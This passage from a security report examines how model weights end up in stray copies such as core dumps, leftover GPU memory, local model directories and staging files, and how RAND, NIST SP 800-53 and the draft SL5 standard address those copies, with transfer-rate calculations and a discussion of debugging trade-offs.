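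As with the tests for leftover GPU data, a scan that finds nothing is only as reliable as the scanner. Microsoft's scanner had reported no key in the company's debugging environment, but that result became doubtful once Microsoft discovered limitations in its scanning. A company can test its scanner by hiding copies of a dummy model in a few realistic places, such as a compressed dump or an old backup, and checking how many the scanner finds.

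### What local tools leave on a computer

Staff may also run models on their own workstations, which a company's server scans don't reach. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examined three popular programs for doing this, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, on Windows 11 and Ubuntu 24.04. The study compared images of the whole disk saved before installing each program and after using it, and also captured memory while the models were running.

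| Program | Where the weights are | What complicates a search |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | In a fixed directory, in files named after their SHA-256 hashes | A setting can move the directory to another drive |
| LM Studio | In a directory named after the publisher and the model | Users can choose a different location |
| llama.cpp | Wherever the user put them | No standard location |

Ollama is the easiest to search because its file names already contain the hashes. It also keeps a list of the files that make up each model. Several models can share one weight file, and Ollama deletes that file only when no model uses it, so removing a model may leave its weights on the disk.

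With LM Studio, folders and descriptions can remain after the weights are gone. They show that the model was on the computer, which is more than Microsoft could establish about its dump. For llama.cpp, the best lead is often the command history, since the command that starts the program includes the path to the model, but users can easily delete that history.

Murtuza recommends searching the whole disk for GGUF headers to find models stored in unusual places. A GGUF file is more useful to a thief than a GPU dump because it contains the architecture and tokenizer as well as the weights.

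The study is a guide for investigators, and its recovery rates are for users' prompts rather than weights. It also leaves out shared servers and the cloud. A company could still use it to decide which directories to check on its employees' computers, particularly if the company lets researchers download unreleased models.

### Taking the weights out of a dump

If a dump doesn't contain weights, nobody has to find it. Researchers have proposed two opposite ways of removing sensitive data from crash dumps.

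Scrash, which Broadwell, Harren and Sastry presented in 2003, removes data from crash reports that developers have identified as sensitive. A developer marks variables in the source code, and an analysis tool works out which other variables could receive the same data. Scrash then changes the program to store all of these variables in a separate region of memory, which it leaves out of the crash report. It protects only the data a developer remembered to mark and whatever the tool could trace from it.

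Desensitization, which Ding and colleagues presented in 2020, keeps data that could help explain a bug or an attack, such as pointers, and replaces the rest with zeros. In tests on programs including web browsers, it removed about 81% of the non-zero bytes from full core dumps. Developers don't have to mark anything, but the method can remove a value that turns out to matter or keep a secret that looks useful.

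Weights suit the first approach better than passwords do, because a serving program normally keeps its weights in a few very large buffers, while a password can end up in dozens of small ones, as in Mozilla. Flags that exclude GPU memory or selected host memory from a dump achieve much the same result without changing the program's code. The second approach would be a sensible addition for host memory, where a loader may have left copies its developers have forgotten. Few weights should look like valid pointers, so this approach would probably remove nearly all of them. Neither study tested a program running a large model.

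Redaction can also fail without anyone noticing, so the company should still treat a redacted dump as sensitive. In Microsoft's original account, staff moved the dump to a less secure network because they believed it contained no key.

### Few places, short lives and a record

Searching is expensive, and changed copies can escape it. The alternative is to control where dumps can go in the first place. An operator can do this in three steps:

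1. Let jobs write only to a few directories, and send all dumps to one protected store. This has to include GPU dumps, which don't pass through the operating system's crash handler.
2. Delete each dump automatically after a fixed period, such as seven days, unless an engineer asks to keep it for a stated reason.
3. Record each dump when the system creates it, with its size, its hash, the job and the version of the model. Add an entry whenever someone opens, copies, moves or deletes it.

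The benefit of automatic deletion depends on how much of the model each dump holds. In the earlier estimate for Llama 3, a careless operator could have accumulated about 32 full dumps in 54 days. If each dump were deleted after seven days, about four would exist at any time.

| Dumps available | Dump covers a whole node | Dump covers one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 32, with no deletion | 87% of the weights | 22% |
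| 4, with deletion after seven days | 23% | 3% |

An intruder who stays in the system and copies each dump as it appears would still get all 32. If a serving node's memory contains the whole model, deleting its dumps only shortens the time in which someone could take the model.

The operator should keep the record much longer than the dumps. If Microsoft's hypothesis is right, about two years passed between the theft and its discovery, and by then the relevant logs were gone. The record needs little storage. A million entries of 1 KB each take up 1 GB, less than a single shard of Llama 3 from a training GPU. The record should also be on a separate system, where an intruder with access to the dumps can't alter it.

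Such a record does not include copies that nobody meant to create, such as weights in swap or a checkpoint that an engineer saved to the wrong directory, so the operator still has to search for them. But the search results are easier to interpret, because any large file outside the permitted places breaks a rule and someone has to explain it.

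## What security standards for model weights require

RAND, NIST and the SL5 Task Force have published security rules that are relevant to incidental copies. Few of the rules mention such copies directly, so an operator has to work out which ones apply to a core dump, a forgotten staging file or uncleared memory.

### RAND's levels and its newer guide

RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels by the strongest attacks that each should stop.

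| Level | Attacks it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
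| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of them | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

One stray copy of the weights can undo the protection of a high security level. Suppose a company protects its official store at SL4 but leaves full GPU dumps in a folder that every engineer can open. An attacker with one stolen password could then take the weights, so the company's real protection is closer to SL1. This is a good reason to follow RAND's advice to hold all copies on a few monitored systems, as long as that includes accidental copies.

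RAND also points out that most people who use weights don't need to read them freely, so it recommends copy-resistant interfaces. Such an interface might let a researcher run a model or measure one layer but not download the whole file. A full core dump bypasses the interface, because the driver writes out whatever is in memory.

The 2024 study treats accidental copies, leaking GPU memory and badly erased drives as routes for an attacker. To address the last of these, RAND's newer online guide, *Baseline Security Controls*, says that companies with their own hardware should store decommissioned equipment securely, record who has custody of it and destroy it, since someone could recover weights from "discarded or relocated equipment". Including relocated equipment is useful because a node that moves to another team can hold the same leftover data as one that goes to a recycler.

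Two other controls in the guide need some care. A backup system whose contents nobody can change is sensible for logs, but if it also backs up a node's local disk, it could preserve a core dump that the company then can't delete. A 90-day retention period for video and access logs at computing facilities would probably have been too short to help Microsoft trace its stolen key.

### The general controls: SC-4, MP-6 and CM-12

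NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is the main US catalogue of security controls. Its control SC-4 requires an organisation to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared system resources. When one user releases memory, the next user must not be able to read what was in it. The control fits leftover GPU and host memory well, and LeftoverLocals is close to a textbook violation of it.

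NIST's explanation of SC-4 leaves out three situations, all of which occur with weights:

- Data that survives on a drive after someone has nominally deleted it, such as an old checkpoint in flash.
- Covert channels, in which two programs cooperate to pass data. Pustelnik and colleagues built one from GPU registers.
- Parts of a system that have only one user or role. If a whole team runs its jobs under one service account, an auditor could decide that SC-4 doesn't require clearing memory between them.

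MP-6 deals with the deleted checkpoint. It requires an organisation to sanitize storage media before disposing of them, giving up control of them or releasing them for reuse, using a method that matches the sensitivity of the data. Chandramouli and Hibbard's guidelines describe the methods. The organisation still has to decide what counts as reuse. If only a change of owner counts, a node could run hundreds of jobs before MP-6 applies to its drive.

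Neither of these two controls covers a core dump in a debugging folder, because it is a live file on a drive still in service. Ordinary access rules apply to it, but they help only if somebody knows the file is there. CM-12 is more useful because it requires an organisation to document where it stores and processes specified information, who has access, and when the location changes. A company that names its weights as the specified information, and counts dumps and snapshots as locations, would have to keep the kind of record that Microsoft lacked.

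### The SL5 draft

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to RAND's highest security level. They work for the SL5 Task Force, which wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, says on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that today's best practice falls short of that level.

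The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) in March 2026. The online edition is marked as updated on 4 June but is still version 0.1. It has 43 controls in ten families, and it omits SC-4, CM-12 and the whole Media Protection family, which contains MP-6.

The draft's omission of these three controls doesn't exempt companies from them. It covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, and Thiergart and colleagues state that SL5 also needs most controls from existing high-security baselines. NIST's high baseline contains all three. The task force has promised to map its requirements to such baselines in later versions. Until then, a company that relied on the draft alone could overlook the controls that matter most for incidental copies of weights.

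The draft puts every system that needs direct access to the weights into a Weight Enclave, an isolated network inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Training, serving, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals take place there. An enclave runs only software the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and the draft prohibits interactive coding in it.

Rules are looser in the larger network, where AI models may write and run research experiments in confined environments without full human review of the code. An engineer who moved a crash dump there to examine it would bring weights closer to the least-reviewed code in the system. This would be like moving a dump from Microsoft's production network to its debugging environment.

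### Weights that only the accelerator can read

The draft's main technical requirement concerns accelerators, the chips that run the model, which in practice are mostly GPUs. The host, meaning the rest of the server and its operating system, must never have the weights in readable form. Loading and running a model would work like this:

1. The accelerator proves its identity and its firmware version to the system that holds the weights. This is called attestation.
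2. The weights arrive encrypted and pass through the host in that form.
3. The accelerator blocks the host from the memory it is about to use, and only then decrypts the weights.
4. It computes with them. If it exchanges data with other accelerators, it encrypts that traffic as well.
5. It encrypts anything it sends out before it gives the host access again.

The keys stay in a part of the accelerator that the host can't read, so even an intruder with full control of the operating system would get only encrypted data.

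None of the draft's controls mentions core dumps, but the design clearly affects each way that copies arise. NVIDIA's current confidential-computing mode has different effects, which the last column covers.

| Route | SL5 draft | NVIDIA's current mode |
|---|---|---|
| Host core dump | Encrypted weights only | Readable weights possible if the dump comes from inside the virtual machine |
| GPU core dump | The accelerator must refuse it or encrypt it | Unavailable without a special developer setting |
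| Memory snapshot | Encrypted before it reaches the host | Readable weights possible if a tool saves them inside the virtual machine |
| Staging file | Encrypted | Depends on whether the operator encrypts the disk |
| Swap | Encrypted weights only | Readable weights possible unless the operator encrypts swap |
| Residual GPU memory | Readable until something clears it | Cleared when the GPU resets |

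(Apart from the entries on developer settings and resets, the table is an inference from the two designs. Nobody seems to have published a test of it.)

In principle, the draft's design handles five of the six routes. An encrypted staging file is harmless as long as the key is safe, and cryptographic erase, which destroys the key, can make every copy unreadable at once if the copies don't share a key with the official store. If a company encrypts its official store and all staging files with one long-lived key, it can't destroy that key without losing the model, and anyone who later obtains the key can read every forgotten file.

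Residual GPU memory is the exception because the accelerator has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. The draft offers some indirect protection, since the host can't read the memory and a later job can run only signed code. The accelerator may also wipe its memory if it detects physical tampering, but the end of a job doesn't trigger that wipe. A signed program with an ordinary bug could still read leftover weights and include them in its output, so SC-4 remains necessary.

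Thiergart and colleagues describe a related problem called a composition attack, in which a compromised host runs several accelerator operations in an order that sends out secret data, although each operation may be harmless and carry a valid signature. A legitimate debugging function that copies memory would fit naturally into such an attack. The draft suggests two defences. The firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as the 2024 research design Ascend-CC does, or the company could combine many operations into a few large kernels and verify that these don't leak data. The draft leaves open whether either defence is feasible for real training and research.

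### What NVIDIA's confidential mode protects today

NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the server's CPU. The TEE encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud provider's software can't read it. The driver inside that virtual machine encrypts data before sending it to the GPU, which decrypts it.

This design therefore differs from the SL5 draft in that the virtual machine is inside the protected area. A normal loader reads the weights unencrypted into the virtual machine's memory, and the driver then encrypts them and sends them to the GPU. If the program crashes before the weights are encrypted, the virtual machine's operating system can write them to a core dump. It can also swap them to disk. Confidential mode protects a customer's weights from the provider, but it does little about copies that the customer's own software leaves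 behind.

The draft criticises the same dependence in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, whose memory isolation and code verification rely on the CPU's TEE. A flaw in the CPU could thus expose a GPU that has no flaw itself. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control both functions. They also object that the security guarantees of commercial products exclude physical attacks. The June edition, in the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, repeats both criticisms unchanged.

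NVIDIA's mode handles residual memory better than the ordinary mode does. According to NVIDIA's operations guide for the mode (2025), the driver and the GPU establish secret keys when the driver starts. If the driver stops, the keys are lost, and the GPU won't set up new ones until a reset has scrubbed it. This should close the gap that Maurice and colleagues found with passthrough in 2014. Even if a provider stops a virtual machine in the middle of a job, the next customer's driver can't start a protected session on a GPU that still contains the old weights.

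However, the scrubbing happens between sessions, not necessarily between jobs. NVIDIA tells operators to keep persistence mode on so that the keys survive. Two consecutive jobs in the same virtual machine can share a session, with no reset between them. They then depend on the driver's normal scrubbing, as on any other NVIDIA GPU.

Confidential mode also blocks developer tools such as Nsight Systems, which engineers use to find out why a program is slow. It doesn't support MPS or MIG, two features that let programs share a GPU, and this removes some opportunities for leaks like LeftoverLocals. The developer setting that allows core dumps weakens the protection, so an operator should never load real weights while that setting is on.

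The mode is also hard to use for frontier training because NVIDIA does not support GPUDirect RDMA in it. This feature lets GPUs in different nodes exchange data without going through host memory. Large training runs exchange data constantly, so they would slow down considerably without it. The mode is easier to use for serving a model that fits on one node.

Closing these gaps takes years because chip designers have to build the features in before production. The draft advises companies to negotiate with suppliers while a chip is still being designed, and it leaves open whether suitable accelerators will exist in time. It also requires companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory. With little extra work, a company could add the known-pattern test for leftover GPU data and extend the search to every file that a forced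 crash produces.

### A limit on outgoing data

Some copies will escape all of these controls. As a backstop, the draft requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The limit should make it impractical to send out a model even if nobody notices the attempt. For a copy of *S* bytes and a limit of *B* bits per second, the transfer takes

$$t = \frac{8S}{B}$$

The draft doesn't set a value for the limit and lists it as an open question. RAND puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, so 2 TB is a reasonable size for an example. With a limit of 1 megabit per second,

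$$\frac{8 \times 2 \times 10^{12}}{10^6} = 1.6 \times 10^7\ \text{s} \approx 185\ \text{days}$$

Smaller copies get out sooner:

| Copy | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Example frontier model | 2 TB | 185 days |
| Largest Llama 3 model, 16-bit | 810 GB | 75 days |
| The same model converted to 4 bits | 203 GB | 19 days |
| Full dump of one 80 GB GPU | 80 GB | 7 days |
| LoRA weights (an assumed size) | 200 MB | 27 minutes |

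These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection, which would stop all legitimate traffic and should attract attention. A patient thief would use a fraction of it and wait longer. If the thief can convert the weights to 4 bits before sending them, the transfer takes only a quarter of the time. If several enclaves hold the same model, the thief could take a different part from each, so an operator should calculate the limit for all enclaves together.

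The LoRA row is a weakness. The draft assumes that a protected model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, and it calls for other controls where this isn't true. The limit gives almost no protection to a company whose secret is a small set of added weights.

For large models, the limit also prevents an honest mistake. An engineer who tries to copy an 80 GB dump to an outside debugging server would wait a week. A dump without memory contents, at perhaps 10 MB, would take 80 seconds. Making the safe kind of dump more convenient in this way is probably more effective than a written policy.

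The transfer limit has no effect on a drive that someone carries out of the building, and a 30 TB drive can hold 15 copies of the 2 TB model. The draft makes carrying drives between enclaves part of normal operations, because any transfer that exceeds the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a company training one model at several sites might exchange updates this way every day.

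Guards would then regularly see drives leave, so one more might not look unusual. The draft's physical controls help by letting only people with the highest internal clearance enter the secure area without an escort, always in pairs and through interlocking doors. But these measures mostly control people, while RAND's custody records and NIST's media controls cover the drive itself. A stolen drive is much less valuable if the enclave's local disks hold only encrypted data.

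### The case for keeping dumps

An engineer could reasonably object to these requirements. A failed run can leave thousands of expensive GPUs idle, and the memory contents are sometimes the only evidence of what went wrong. If a calculation suddenly produces invalid numbers, knowing which instruction failed may not explain why, because the cause could be a particular value in a particular layer. Under the draft, the engineer can't open an interactive session in the enclave to find it. Each extra hour of downtime on 16,384 GPUs wastes 16,384 GPU-hours, and the company is certain to lose that computing time, while the theft may never happen.

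The objection is reasonable, but it applies to few failures. In the earlier estimate for Llama 3, only about 32 of 419 unexpected interruptions were of a type that might produce a GPU core dump. For many of those, engineers could still identify the faulty kernel and instruction from a dump without memory, as in You's test.

If that isn't enough, the engineer can follow You's advice and reproduce the fault without the real weights. The draft keeps the larger network open so that engineers can run such quick experiments. Reproducing the fault without the real weights won't work if it depends on the trained values or appears only at full scale.

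For those cases, the engineer could restart from the last checkpoint inside the enclave with extra logging. The checkpoint is an intended copy in a protected place, so this adds little risk. Restarting uses GPU time, though, and a fault that depends on timing or one failing chip may not recur.

A small number of faults still require someone to have the full memory. For these, the company could allow a dump on request, keep it inside the enclave and encrypt it with a key that two people must release together. The draft already requires two authorised people for sensitive operations on weights. Signed tools could examine the dump and report only results, such as which layer contains invalid numbers and at which positions. The system could delete the file after a few days.

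Debugging under the draft's rules would be slower than usual, because engineers rarely know in advance which questions to ask, and every new analysis script would need testing and a signature before it could run. A company could reduce the delay by preparing a general set of inspection tools before a run starts. It would still lose some time on the hardest bugs, but that seems worth accepting to avoid keeping a full dump of every crash.
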